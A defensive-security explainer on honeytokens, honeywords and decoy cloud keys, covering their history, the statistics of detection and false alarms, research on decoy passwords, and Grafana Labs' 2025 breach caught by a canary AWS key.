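# Honeytokens and decoy secrets that signal when stolen material is used

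## What a honeytoken is and how it raises an alert

A honeytoken is a piece of data with no legitimate use, which its owner plants and monitors so that any contact with it raises an alert. Examples include a false patient record in a hospital database, a password for an account that nobody holds, a spreadsheet with a tempting name, and an invented address on a mailing list. Honeytokens are also called canary tokens, and one in the form of a password, access key or login token is called a canary credential. A decoy document is a false or marked file that is made to look valuable and monitored in the same way. Nobody has a reason to touch any of these items, so anyone who does has either made a mistake or was snooping.

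The honeytoken descends from the honeypot, a decoy machine that a defender puts on a network and lets people attack, in order to notice them and study what they do. Lance Spitzner, who ran a volunteer group of honeypot researchers called the Honeynet Project, described a honeytoken as "a honeypot that is not a computer" in an essay that Symantec (2003) published. In practice, the main difference is that a honeytoken takes less work. Someone has to maintain a decoy machine, and according to NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards agency's catalogue of safeguards, the machine also needs some isolation so that malicious code aimed at it does not infect the real systems. A honeytoken requires only one false record or file, and Thinkst, a security company, hosts a free service that generates dozens of kinds. As Zeltser explains in *Plant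 Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, the user picks a type, gives an email address for the alerts and leaves the resulting file, key or web address where a thief might look.

Honeytokens and honeypots often work together, since a false password can lead to a decoy machine, and sellers tend to blur the distinction between them. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to know how your business is using honeypots*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) separates them by purpose, with honeytokens and other tripwires used to alert an organisation that someone has got in, and honeypots used to gather intelligence about attackers. The NCSC has since run a trial with 121 British organisations and 14 suppliers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reported in December 2025 that inconsistent terminology had made it hard for the organisations to understand what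 the suppliers were selling.

### Where the idea came from

The practice is much older than the word "honeytoken". Companies that rented out mailing lists risked a customer paying to use a list once, then copying it and using it again. *Privacy and Direct Mail Advertising* (Ballard, 1979) describes how list owners added decoy names, such as those of their own executives, and checked what mail arrived for them. According to ClickZ's *Direct Email Discipline*, written in 2000 when the same trick was moving to email, the contract allowed the renter one letter to the decoy address, so a second meant that the renter had broken it. Spitzner had also read of map-makers who drew in false towns or roads to catch competitors selling copies.

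Later writers return to a computing case that began in August 1986, when an intruder broke into machines at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. In *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, Stoll (1988) describes how he and his colleagues let the intruder continue while they traced him. The trace reached a German city but went no further, because he never stayed connected long enough for the telephone technicians to find his line. So the staff wrote several files of fake memos about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, whose initials were among his search terms. They attached alarms to the files and made them readable only by the owner and the system manager. Ordinary users could therefore not stumble on them, but the intruder could read them because he had already gained a system manager's powers. He found the files and read for more than an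 hour, which gave the technicians time to complete the trace.

The files also contained form letters offering further documents by post from a fictitious secretary. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to her, asking to join the mailing list and requesting certain classified information. Stoll inferred that the contents of the files had travelled from Germany to a contact in America. In March 1989, West German authorities announced the arrest of three hackers. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring* reported the allegation that they had sold military passwords and codes to the Soviets. The laboratory already knew it had an intruder before it planted the false files, which kept the intruder connected for an hour and later provided evidence of where the material went.

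Augusto Paes de Barros, a programmer, introduced the word "honeytokens" on 21 February 2003 in a message to a mailing list on intrusion detection. He asked why defenders used only decoy hosts and networks when accounts and documents would do as well. By honeytokens he meant information that should never be flowing over a network, so that its appearance there shows that something is wrong. Spitzner (2003), in *HoneyTokens*, forwarded the message to the honeypot researchers' own list the same day. His reply to Paes de Barros, Spitzner (2003), *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS*, already contains a working design: a Word document titled "payroll" or "research and development", filled with anything, plus a twenty-character tracking number for the network's sensors to look for. The number was meant to be unique enough that innocent traffic would hardly ever match it. The Symantec essay followed in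 July and gave the word its standard definition.

### Four ways a signal can arise

A honeytoken does nothing until the thief acts. The kind of honeytoken determines which act reveals the thief and where the signal appears. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them can run it. A thief with a full copy doesn't need to return to the owner's systems, so the last column of this table matters most for weights.

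| Signal | What the thief must do | Where the signal arises | Once the material has left the owner's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access alert | Read, copy or move the decoy | The owner's own logs, databases and network sensors | No longer works |
| Use alert | Present a stolen decoy credential | The service that receives the credential | Works, if the thief tries the credential |
| Beacon | Open or load the file on a connected machine | The owner's server, when the file's request arrives | Works, unless the machine is offline |
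| Recognition | Publish, send out or serve the material | Wherever the owner comes across the planted mark | Works, with no limit of time |

The hospital record is Spitzner's own example of an access alert. A large hospital may hold millions of records and have hundreds of staff who are each allowed to see some of them. Tracking who may see which records is so complex that false alarms become a serious problem. The administrator can instead add a record for a nonexistent patient named John F. Kennedy and have the database send a warning if anyone opens it. Spitzner thought the method was best suited to detecting insiders, who already have passwords and know where the interesting files are.

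An access alert can also come from a sensor that searches network traffic for a planted string, such as a false credit card number. *A New Way to Catch a Hacker* (Thompson, 2003) reports that Pete Herzog, of the Institute for Security and Open Methodologies, put memos with particular typing errors into private databases and then watched company networks for those errors. Tracing them often led to caches of illegal material. A thief can easily evade this kind of sensor by compressing the files and locking them with a password before moving them, which changes the bytes so that the sensor finds no match. Monitoring the database or the file itself still detects the access, because the thief has to read the data to compress it.

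In Thompson's article, Adrian Lamo, a hacker who claimed to have entered the systems of several large companies, said that honeytokens did not worry him, partly because he ran credit checks to make sure that the Social Security numbers he found were real. Spitzner answered that the check made no difference, since the alarm should go off as soon as anyone opens the record. Spitzner was right about honeytokens that raise an alert on access. If a decoy raises an alert only when someone uses it, however, checking first is a sound defence, provided that the check does not itself count as a use.

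A use alert is raised when the thief tries to use the stolen material. In Spitzner's example, an administrator plants a false email in the chief financial officer's mailbox, apparently from the help desk, giving a new login and password for a finance server that is actually a honeypot. Anyone who enters that password there has been reading the officer's mail, and if each vice-president's mailbox holds a different password, the login also shows whose mail was read. The alert works even if the thief has taken the email to another country, because the login attempt still reaches a machine that the owner watches. A decoy cloud key works the same way, though Zeltser puts the delay for Thinkst's Amazon keys at 2 to 30 minutes. A thief who wants only the documents may never try a password, in which case no alert is raised.

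A beacon is a request that a file or program sends to the owner's server when someone opens or loads it, so the thief does not have to log in anywhere to trigger it. According to NIST's catalogue, data that can "call home" in this way may show the owner where the stolen copy is and by what path it left. A thief can counter this by opening the files only on a computer with no internet connection, as Thompson's article already explained.

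An owner can detect a theft by recognizing a mark in the stolen material, which requires no connection or cooperating service. NIST's simplest example is a false name and email address in an internal database. If a message arrives at that address, someone outside has probably obtained a copy. The letter to Stoll's imaginary secretary was a signal of the same kind, and it came months after the access alert from the same files. If each recipient has a slightly different copy, the mark can also show whose copy leaked. This method fails if the thief keeps the material private, because the owner has to come across the mark. For example, if someone stole model weights and ran the model only in private, the owner would not detect the theft this way.

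### How many decoys a thief touches

Suppose an owner keeps 100 secrets, of which 5 are decoys, and a thief who has copied all of them tries some at random. The first try misses the decoys with probability 95/100. If it does, the second misses with probability 94/99, the third with 93/98, and so on. Multiplying ten such fractions gives about 0.58, so a thief who tries 10 secrets has about a 42% chance of trying at least one decoy. The chance rises to about 97% for a thief who tries 50. In general, with n secrets, d decoys and k tries, the probability of trying at least one decoy is 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things out of a.

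A few decoys are enough to catch a thief who tries most of the secrets, but they are rather weak against one who tries only a few. To have about a 90% chance of catching a thief who tries only 10 secrets, the owner would need 20 decoys among the 100. If the decoys raise an alert when accessed, a thief who copies all 100 secrets is certain to be detected. If they respond only to use, the copying goes undetected until the thief tries a decoy.

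All of this assumes that the thief chooses at random. A tempting decoy will work better than the calculation suggests, because people try the password labelled "admin" first. A thief who can recognise every decoy will avoid them all, however many the owner plants. Recognising only some of them also makes an alert much less likely. If the thief can spot 4 of the 5 decoys and avoids those, 10 tries among the remaining 96 secrets hit the last decoy only about 10% of the time. Zeltser warns that researchers have catalogued recognisable features of the tokens that Thinkst hosts, and he advises owners who expect a sophisticated attacker to host their own, or at least to surround the tokens with realistic material. The seller of decoy email addresses in ClickZ's article also tried to prevent recognition, so a renter who looked up the decoy's domain would find what appeared to be an ordinary registration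 from Tempe, Arizona.

### How often an alert is real

Honeytokens are appealing largely because they should rarely go off. In the February 2003 exchange, Spitzner said that many organisations got 5,000 alerts a day from their intrusion detection systems, while a honeypot in the same place might produce 5 or 10. Thompson compared those older systems to car alarms, which go off by accident so often that people stop paying attention.

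Innocent contact can also trigger an alert. An employee may open the wrong folder, and Spitzner acknowledged that the person behind an alert might just be confused, so the owner needs other evidence to establish intent. Zeltser calls decoy web addresses the noisiest type of honeytoken, because people click on links and because programs that automatically test code or index documents fetch any address they find.

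Nobody in these accounts has measured the rates that determine how much this matters, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 honeytokens, a 10% chance of an intrusion in any year and a 50% chance that an intruder trips one. Counting one alert per detected intrusion, it can expect 0.05 real alerts a year, or one every twenty years. If each token also has a 0.1% yearly chance of innocent contact, the organisation can expect one false positive a year (an alert caused by a legitimate user or program), and only about 5% of alerts are real. If the chance of innocent contact is 0.001% per token instead, false positives fall to 0.01 a year and about 83% of alerts are real. At 0.005%, half the alerts are real.

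The 5% figure describes an organisation that gets roughly one alert a year, which almost any organisation can investigate. It would be a poor basis for an automatic response, such as shutting down a service whenever a token fires. Planting more tokens increases false positives proportionally without changing the number of intrusions. With 10,000 tokens at the lower rate of 0.001%, an alert would be real only half the time even if every intruder tripped one. The NCSC wants to deploy two million honeytokens across the country, which would produce 2,000 false alerts a year at a rate of 0.1% per token, or 20 at 0.001%. Where the tokens are placed, and which programs come across them, may matter more than how many there are.

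A lack of alerts is harder to interpret. The NCSC's trial found that badly configured decoys may detect nothing and give their owners a false sense of security, Infosecurity Magazine reported. In the example above, half of all intruders trigger no alert even when the decoys are configured perfectly, so a year without alerts lowers the probability that someone broke in only from 10% to about 5%.

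## Decoy passwords in stolen password files and on breached websites

If a website stores its users' passwords as plain text, anyone who copies the file can read them all. Sites therefore normally store a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes what she typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who has the file can do the same offline, hashing guesses until one matches, and the site has no way to detect it. *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) cites measurements in which a billion guesses recovered about 40% of the passwords that people chose under an eight-character minimum. A single graphics card could make almost 3 billion guesses a second against MD5, an old and fast hash function. Sites can choose a slower function, such as Argon2id. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World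 Authentication Security* (Das and Kundu, 2025) estimates that Argon2id limits an attacker to about 60 guesses a second, so 5 billion guesses at one password would take 2.7 years.

Slow hashing delays attackers, but it doesn't help a site detect that its password file was stolen, and sites often find out very late. *A Security Analysis of Honeywords* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) lists several cases. Someone stole 68 million Dropbox passwords in 2012, and Dropbox asked the affected users to change them four years later, when the data surfaced in public. The gap was eight years for MySpace.

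### Honeywords and the honeychecker

Some administrators already kept decoy accounts, but a thief may be able to tell the invented usernames from real ones. Juels and Rivest proposed adding decoy passwords to every real account instead. For each user, the site stores k passwords, one real and k − 1 decoys called honeywords. The user knows only the real password and needn't know that the decoys exist.

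Suppose a user picks the password BG+7y45 and k is 4. The site makes three decoys by changing the last three characters, shuffles the four candidates, and stores their hashes in this order:

1. BG+7q03
2. BG+7m55
3. BG+7y45
4. BG+7o92

It then sends the number 3 to a separate, well-protected machine called the honeychecker and keeps no record of which candidate was real. The honeychecker holds one small number per user and never receives a password or a hash. It accepts only two commands, one to set the number and one to check it.

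When someone tries to log in, the site hashes the password and looks for it among the four. If it matches none of them, the login fails as usual. If it matches the fourth, the site sends the number 4 to the honeychecker, which raises an alarm because 4 is not this user's number. An outsider would be unlikely to guess BG+7o92, so whoever typed it has probably cracked a stolen copy of the file. Depending on its policy, the site might then lock the account, let the intruder into a decoy system, or make every user choose a new password.

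A thief who steals only the honeychecker's numbers can't log in as anyone. Stealing the password file as well defeats the scheme, but leaves the site no worse off than before it had honeywords.

How well decoy passwords work depends on whether the thief can pick out the real one. Juels and Rivest call a method of making decoys ε-flat if ε is the highest chance any attacker has of picking the real password from the k candidates (the real password and its decoys) in one guess. ε can't be lower than 1/k, because a blind guess succeeds that often. They recommend k = 20. If the thief can't tell the candidates apart, the first login succeeds 5% of the time and sets off the alarm 95% of the time. The chance of getting into three accounts in a row without an alarm is 1 in 8,000.

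They also thought that much worse decoys would still be useful. If each login carried only a 25% risk of an alarm, a thief who tried ten accounts would trigger at least one alarm about 94% of the time. The 94% figure assumes that every account is equally risky for the thief, which turned out to be wrong.

### Picking out the real password

Juels and Rivest warn that some decoys are easy to spot: among 57\*flavors, 57\*flavrbn and 57\*flavctz, the first is obviously the one a person chose. Let U(x) be the probability that a user picks password x, and G(x) the probability that the decoy generator produces it. If the generator works independently of the real password, the likelihood that a candidate is real is proportional to U(x)/G(x), so the thief's best guess is the candidate with the highest ratio. Decoys are perfectly flat when U and G are identical, since every ratio is then 1.

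Users don't choose passwords at random, and thieves can estimate U from the many password lists that have leaked. Wang and colleagues gathered ten such lists, containing 104 million passwords, and used them to attack the four main methods that Juels and Rivest had proposed for sites that don't want to interfere with how users choose passwords. In most experiments they split one site's list in half, generated 19 decoys for each password in one half, and used the other half to estimate how popular each candidate was. Their simplest attack tried the most popular candidate first. More advanced versions used the statistical models found in password-cracking software, which also assign probabilities to passwords that have never leaked. Other versions also used the victim's name, birthday and similar details.

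| What the thief has | Real password chosen on the first guess | Alarm on the first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that separates the candidates | 5% | 95% |
| A list of leaked passwords | 29–33% | 67–71% |
| A cracking model trained on leaked passwords | 34–49% | 51–66% |
| A cracking model and personal details | 57–68% | 32–43% |

Each range covers the four methods. The leaked-list figures are averages over all ten lists, while the last two rows come from users of one Chinese shopping site, Dodonew. Personal details help because many people put them in their passwords. The share of users who did so ranged from 13% among members of a hacker forum to 51% on another site.

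Some real passwords are much easier to pick out than the averages suggest. On Dodonew, 1.4% of users had the password 123456, but the method that changes the last few characters produced it as a decoy about 250 times less often. A thief who sees 123456 among someone's candidates can be nearly certain that it is real. The thief can therefore start with the accounts where the real password is obvious. Wang and colleagues assumed that a site would tolerate 10,000 decoy logins before shutting down. With perfect decoys, a thief would get into about 526 accounts by then, but the researchers' attack got into at least 710,000 of the 8.1 million.

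A site that reacted to the first alarm would do much better, though perhaps not well enough. Wang and colleagues also tested decoys taken directly from a password-cracking model, which are harder on average to tell from real passwords. The thief could still enter 58,122 accounts before trying a decoy.

Few thieves are likely to have half of the target site's passwords to learn from. When the researchers used an English-language list against the Chinese site instead, the simple attack's success rate fell from 38% to 20%. But the thief may not need an outside list, because the stolen file contains every real password, and the common ones appear in it more often than the decoy generator would put them there. An attack that relied on the file alone chose correctly 33% of the time.

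### Better decoys, and what they cost

Wang and colleagues argue that decoys made by randomly changing parts of the real password can't be repaired, because a popular password will almost never have 19 equally popular variants. They got better results from an equal mix of three models: a plain list of leaked passwords, which is accurate for common ones, and two cracking models that do better on rare ones. With this mix, the thief's first guess succeeded 11% of the time, and the thief got into 1,113 accounts while setting off 10,000 alarms, about twice the ideal number of accounts. They tested this on a single site with their own attacks, and they warn that a better attack might do more damage. *Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model* (2025) gives a theoretical analysis of an attacker who knows the full distribution of human passwords. Earlier work had tested particular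 attack programs, which can show that decoys are weak but not that they are safe.

Juels and Rivest also proposed a method that these experiments didn't cover. The site gives the user three random digits to add to the end of her chosen password, and the decoys differ from the real password only in those digits. Because a machine picks the real digits too, information about the user doesn't help the thief find the real password, and the decoys are perfectly flat. The drawback is that users have to remember three more digits for every site.

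Decoys that resemble the real password also make false alarms more likely. Suppose a site stores 19 decoys with each real password (k = 20) and makes them by changing two digits. Someone who knows a user's password, perhaps after tricking her into revealing it, has a 19% chance of entering a decoy by changing those digits at random, even without having seen the password file. If the site resets everyone's password at the first alarm, that person can temporarily lock out every user. If the site changes three digits instead, the 19 decoys are drawn from 999 possibilities and the chance falls to about 2%. To keep typing errors from setting off the alarm, Juels and Rivest suggest choosing endings that differ by multiples of 13, so that one wrong digit or two swapped neighbours cannot turn the real password into a decoy.

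The conflict is sharper when the thief knows the same person's passwords on other sites. The thief can easily dismiss a decoy that looks nothing like those passwords, but an outsider can easily guess one that closely resembles them. Huang, Bauer and Reiter (2024) found in *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* that, for passwords people choose themselves, no existing decoy generator came near the ideal on both false alarms and missed breaches.

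Wang and Reiter's *Bernoulli Honeywords* (2024) describes a scheme that lets a site calculate its false-alarm rate. Every possible password other than the real one has the same fixed probability of being a decoy. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, for example, each wrong guess by an outsider has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm. A user whose password is the 10,000th most popular can then expect about ten decoys more popular than the real password, which hide it well. A user with the 100th most popular password has only about a 10% chance of having even one. Raising the probability would protect the second user better, but it would increase false alarms in the same proportion.

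### Detection without a honeychecker

Even perfect decoys fail if the thief can test them on another site. Many people use the same password on several sites, and a second site cannot detect that 19 of the 20 passwords someone is trying are decoys from the first. The password that works there is almost certainly the real one, so the thief can then use it to log in to the first site without setting off an alarm.

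Wang and Reiter, in *Using Amnesia to Detect Credential Database Breaches* (2021), give this as one of two reasons why honeywords have seen so little use. The other is the need for a honeychecker. They ask why a site that can keep one machine's data secret from an intruder who has taken everything else couldn't have protected the password file in the same way. Juels and Rivest would answer that a machine with two commands and a list of small numbers is much easier to defend than a whole login system. That seems fair, though someone still has to run the extra machine.

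Wang and Reiter's design, Amnesia, works without a honeychecker or any record of which candidate is real. Each candidate is either marked or unmarked, and the marks are in the same file that the thief steals. The site accepts a marked password and treats an unmarked one as evidence of a breach. After a successful login, the site sometimes redraws the marks, always marking the password just entered and marking each of the others with a fixed probability.

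If a thief logs in with a marked decoy, the login succeeds. If the site then redraws the marks, the decoy always keeps its mark, but the real password may lose its mark. If the real password is unmarked when the owner next logs in, her login sets off the alarm.

Suppose there are 19 decoys, the site redraws its marks after half of all logins, and each candidate other than the password just entered is marked half the time. A thief who has stolen the file once will try a marked candidate, and has a 10% chance of choosing the real password if nothing else distinguishes it. If the thief chooses a decoy, the owner's next login raises the alarm 25% of the time. A single intrusion therefore has about a 22% chance of being detected, and a thief who enters ten accounts once each has a 92% chance of being caught after their owners return. Stealing the file repeatedly helps the thief, because the owner's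 password is always marked after she logs in, while each decoy is marked only half the time. Three copies, each with fresh marks, would raise the chance of choosing correctly from 10% to about 37%. The site can make repeated theft less useful by marking more of the decoys, but the alarm then becomes less likely.

So a site that uses Amnesia instead of a honeychecker gets a later and less certain alarm, and the intruder gets in before it goes off. Amnesia also still needs decoys that the thief can't tell from real passwords.

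Wang and Reiter add cooperation between sites to deal with reused passwords. When someone enters a wrong password for the same user at another participating site, a cryptographic protocol passes it to the site storing the candidate passwords only if it matches one of them. The other site can't fake a breach, and each response takes at most about 10 milliseconds to produce. The protection covers only participating sites, so a thief can still test passwords anywhere else.

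Both schemes also assume that the thief copies the file but does not tamper with the login software. Someone who controls that software can record each password as its owner types it. Genç, Lenzini and colleagues (2018) studied honeywords under that kind of attack in *A Security Analysis, and a Fix, of a Code-Corrupted Honeywords System*.

Das and Kundu report that no major login platform had adopted honeywords more than a decade after they were first proposed. They attribute this partly to doubts about the decoys and partly to the work of adding them. Standard login frameworks have no built-in way to add honeywords, so a company would have to rebuild part of its login process and ensure the extra step didn't slow logins.

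### Tripwire: detecting a breach from outside

A site has to install honeywords before the theft. *Tripwire* (DeBlasio, Savage and colleagues, 2017) tested a way for an outsider to detect a breach at a site that had not prepared for one. The researchers created email accounts that nobody used and registered each address at a single website, reusing the email account's password. A thief who stole that site's passwords and tried them on its users' email accounts would log in to the decoy account. The email provider gave the researchers login records. Because each address was registered at only one site, a successful login identified the site whose passwords had been stolen.

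The researchers used both easy and hard passwords, which gave some idea of how a breached site had stored them. According to Security Magazine, if a thief got into only the account with the easy password, the site had probably hashed its passwords properly, so only the weak one could be cracked. If the thief also got into the account with the hard password, the site had probably stored passwords as plain text or protected them badly.

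The pilot study covered more than 2,300 sites for over a year and found 19 breaches, or about 1% of the sample. UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Develop Simple Tool to Detect Website Data Breach* extrapolates this rate to the whole web, suggesting that tens of millions of sites could be breached every year, including ten of the thousand most visited. Nineteen cases are a small basis for such a broad estimate. Sampling error alone could put the underlying rate for similar sites anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.3%, and the university's finding that popular sites were just as likely to be hacked as unpopular ones depends on very few examples. The method also misses many thefts, so the true rate may well be higher.

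The researchers told the affected sites about their findings, but none of the sites told their customers. According to Wang and Reiter, one obstacle was that sites were unwilling to trust the evidence. This is a general problem when a site learns of a theft from outsiders. A login to a decoy mailbox is strong evidence that a password leaked, but it doesn't show how the intruder got in, when it happened or what else they took. A site that found no trace of a break-in in its own records had only the researchers' word for it, and the researchers were relying on the email provider to be honest and not to have been hacked. With honeywords, the alarm goes off on the site's own machines, so the site doesn't have to rely on evidence from outsiders.

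Like any alert triggered by use, Tripwire catches only thieves who try what they stole, and they have to try it on email accounts. It misses thieves who use the passwords only on the breached site or keep the file for later. Snoeren, the study's senior author, said that any major email provider could offer the service, and a provider running it across millions of sites would detect far more breaches than a small research team.

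## Decoy cloud keys in the two attacks on Grafana Labs

No major login platform uses honeywords, but decoy keys for cloud services are easy to obtain and have caught real intruders. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out computers and storage that customers control through their own programs. A program identifies itself with an access key, which consists of an ID, similar to a username, and a secret. Developers leave these keys in configuration files, code and build systems, where thieves look for them. Haroon Meer, the founder of Thinkst, argued in Dark Reading's *Credential Canaries Create Minefield for Attackers* that an attacker who finds such a key has little choice but to try it.

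### How a decoy key raises an alert

To make a decoy key, the owner creates a user in an AWS account, issues it a genuine key and blocks the user from doing anything. *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials*, a guide by Tracebit, which sells decoys, recommends explicitly denying the user every action. Merely granting the user no permissions is riskier, because a resource such as a storage folder can have its own access rules, which might let the user in.

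Nobody can block a key from making the GetCallerIdentity request, which returns the account and user that the key belongs to. Thieves commonly use this request to test whether a key works. A decoy key therefore passes the test, and running the test counts as using the key.

AWS records most requests in a log called CloudTrail. The owner sets up a rule that looks for the decoy's key ID in new log entries and sends a message when it finds a match. Trend Micro gives the commands for such a filter.

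Log entries take a few minutes to arrive. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average of about 5 minutes, without a guarantee. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured a week of entries in Tracebit's accounts. The average delay was about 2.5 minutes and 99% of entries arrived within little more than 5, but the slowest took over 16 hours. When an account had little activity, nearly every entry took five minutes. Cox thinks AWS starts a five-minute timer at the first request and delivers everything from that period together. An account that contains only decoys would also have little activity, so five minutes is probably a better estimate for it than the 2.5-minute average.

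Some requests never appear in the log, so Thinkst Canary, the company's paid service, also checks several times a day whether anyone has used each key. AWS keeps a separate record of when, where and for which service someone last used a long-lived key, and Tracebit doubts that a thief could use the key without updating that record.

If each place has its own decoy key, the keys show where the thief has been, as Spitzner's mailbox passwords do. With a different key on each of 100 laptops, the owner can identify the laptop from the key ID in the log instead of having to examine all 100 after an alert. Tracebit suggests keeping a private table that matches keys to places, because anyone who has a key can look up the name of the AWS user it belongs to, and a descriptive name might reveal sensitive information. One AWS account can have 5,000 users with two keys each, enough for 10,000 places.

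Temporary decoy keys also help the owner narrow down when the theft happened. AWS issues temporary keys that last up to 36 hours, so if someone uses a decoy of this kind, the theft must have happened since the owner issued it. With a permanent key planted two years ago, the theft could have happened at any point in those two years. But a thief who waits two days before trying a temporary key will not set off the alert.

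### The attack of April 2025

Grafana Labs makes mostly open-source software for monitoring computer systems. It keeps its code on GitHub, where an outsider can copy a project (a "fork"), change the copy and offer the change back as a "pull request". GitHub can run automated jobs called workflows when a pull request arrives, for example to test the new code.

When an outsider starts one of these workflows, it can access the project's stored credentials if it uses the `pull_request_target` setting, but not if it uses `pull_request`. The `pull_request_target` setting is meant for chores such as labelling pull requests, and it becomes dangerous when the workflow acts on anything the outsider wrote.

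On 25 April 2025, a Grafana employee made a change that switched one workflow from the first setting to the second. The change took effect at 17:52, according to *Lessons from that security incident when everything went wrong*, a talk by Andersson and Moore, two members of the company's security staff. The workflow also inserted the name of the outsider's branch (a named version of the code) into a command, so the attacker chose a branch name that the machine would read partly as an instruction to download and run a script.

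A security researcher spotted the fault and reported it through the company's bug bounty programme, but the staff didn't see the report in time. At 04:30 the next morning, less than eleven hours after the change, the attacker exploited it using Gato-X, a tool that searches GitHub for such faults. The script copied all the credentials that GitHub had supplied to the workflow. According to Grafana Labs' first statement, *Grafana security update* (2025), the attacker then deleted the fork to hide the theft and used a stolen credential to repeat the attack on four private repositories (stores of project code).

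The stolen credentials included one of the thousands of decoys that Grafana had planted. At 06:15 the attacker ran TruffleHog, a program that finds credentials and tests whether they work. It sent a GetCallerIdentity request with the decoy AWS key, and Thinkst, which supplied the key, alerted Grafana's security team. (Moore also gives the time as 16:15 once in the talk, but the response had already started by then.) TruffleHog recognises Thinkst's free keys and skips them, but Grafana was paying for a version that TruffleHog didn't recognise. Andersson said that TruffleHog's tests look much like normal login traffic in the logs, so the team would have struggled to notice them without a decoy.

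Grafana declared an incident at 08:00 and understood the full extent of the attack by 11:00. Staff removed the faulty workflow, disabled all workflows in public repositories, replaced the exposed credentials and stopped releasing software. The decoy had alerted them to the theft, and they used GitHub's logs to learn how it had happened. The attacker had deleted pull requests and workflow run records but couldn't erase the copies of the logs that Grafana kept in its own system.

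The company finished its investigation on 12 May. In its review, also headed *Grafana security update* (2025), the company concluded that the attacker had obtained some credentials and a repository of tools. It found no altered code and no access to customer data or to production systems, the machines that run the live service. Grafana's accounts differ on which repositories were involved. The first statement implies one public and four private, while Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025), posted in August, refers to five public ones.

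The August post also says that staff contained the intrusion "within minutes" of the alert. That is hard to reconcile with the talk, which put an hour and three quarters between the alert and the declaration of an incident. The response was probably still fast enough. Grafana believed that the attacker wanted to collect credentials for later use, and its first statement cited a report by the security company Mandiant that thieves take 11 days on average to exploit a stolen credential.

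Moore said the team had been "a tiny bit lucky" that the attacker tested the keys. Without that test, staff would presumably have found the faulty workflow eventually, once they read the bug report, but they wouldn't have learned from the report that someone had already exploited the workflow.

### Where Grafana puts its decoys

Build systems are a good place for decoys because they hold many credentials and run code from many sources. Tracebit reports that a decoy AWS key also exposed the breach of CircleCI, a service that builds and tests other companies' software.

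GitHub lets a company store a credential either for one repository or for its organisation, and Grafana plants decoy AWS keys at both levels. An alert from an organisation-wide key shows that someone has broken into a repository, and an alert from a repository's own key shows which one. According to the August post, this let the team find the attacker's exact point of entry in April. Grafana also plants decoy documents in shared Google Drive folders, addresses in unused mailboxes and web addresses in unused parts of its domain. By August it claimed to have tens of thousands of decoys.

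When someone uses a decoy, Thinkst's service notifies Grafana's incident-management software, which posts a message in Slack and starts alerting the security staff on duty and their managers. Each decoy has a note giving its owner and location, so whoever receives the alert knows where to look. Grafana advises acknowledging alerts quickly because Thinkst's service may otherwise group later alerts with the first, and staff could miss that someone else has tried the same key from a different address.

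After an alert, the team replaces the used decoy but keeps it for the investigation, since the thief might reuse or sell it. The replacement gets an ordinary name, such as AWS_API_CREDS, instead of one like CANARY_TOKEN_AWS. Grafana also recommends deliberately setting off a few decoys to check that the alerts arrive and that staff know how to respond.

Before Grafana Labs told its staff about the decoys, a handful of employees set some off while looking around. The security team asked why they had used the credentials, then closed the alerts. Announcing the decoys prevents many such accidents but also warns any employee who is thinking of stealing something. Grafana Labs recommends putting few decoy keys in public repositories, because automated scanners try whatever keys they find there and trigger more alerts.

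### How soon people try keys left in public

Several researchers have exposed AWS keys to see how quickly the scanners respond. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a test with 75 keys, each in its own private GitHub repository. Codatus made each repository public for one of five periods, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories per period. The fastest first use of a key came 6 minutes after its repository became public, and most came at around 8 minutes. Outsiders used the keys 139 times.

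| Who used the keys | Uses | Repositories | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation with two internet addresses | 126 | 32 | Checked repeatedly, for a day, that the keys still worked |
| One machine running TruffleHog | 8 | 8 | Checked each key once |
| One other machine | 5 | 2 | Tried to list the account's computers and databases |

Of the 139 uses, 38 came after a repository was made private again. GitHub's scanner reported every key to AWS, which restricted what the key could do, but only 4.5 to 9 hours after the exposure.

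A decoy key records when someone first uses it, not when someone first reads the code, so the test doesn't quite support Codatus's conclusion that a newly public repository stays undiscovered for six minutes. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, emailed Codatus about nine of the repositories, but Codatus couldn't connect GitGuardian with any of the recorded uses. Codatus also has a commercial interest, since it plans to sell a service that warns companies when a repository becomes public.

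The table also shows that outsiders tried at most 42 of the 75 keys. Short exposures explain some of the rest, as nobody tried any of the 15 keys that were public for only 60 seconds. But at least 18 of the other 60 also went untried. Almost all the activity came from one operation, so the timings may mostly reflect how often that operation scans GitHub.

Other tests found faster responses. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* reports an earlier experiment in which the first attacker had finished less than four minutes after the key appeared. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* cites a test by the security company Cybenari in which someone used a key from GitHub after 127 seconds. The response time depends heavily on where the key is posted. A diary by the SANS Internet Storm Center reports that outsiders, almost all from one company, tested keys on GitHub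 within minutes, while keys posted elsewhere went untested for days.

CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes a server that looked like exposed AI infrastructure and held decoy AWS keys for five days in May 2026. Six apparently separate operators took keys, and most of the stolen keys were tested against AWS in under 90 seconds. That time seems to be measured from the theft, whereas Codatus measured from exposure, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

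All these experiments measured people who collect keys in bulk, usually with software that tests each key automatically. Grafana's attacker used similar software but had chosen a particular company, and took an hour and three quarters to test the keys. The experiments make it plausible that many thieves will try a decoy, but they provide little evidence about patient thieves or those who want something other than credentials.

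### The attack of May 2026

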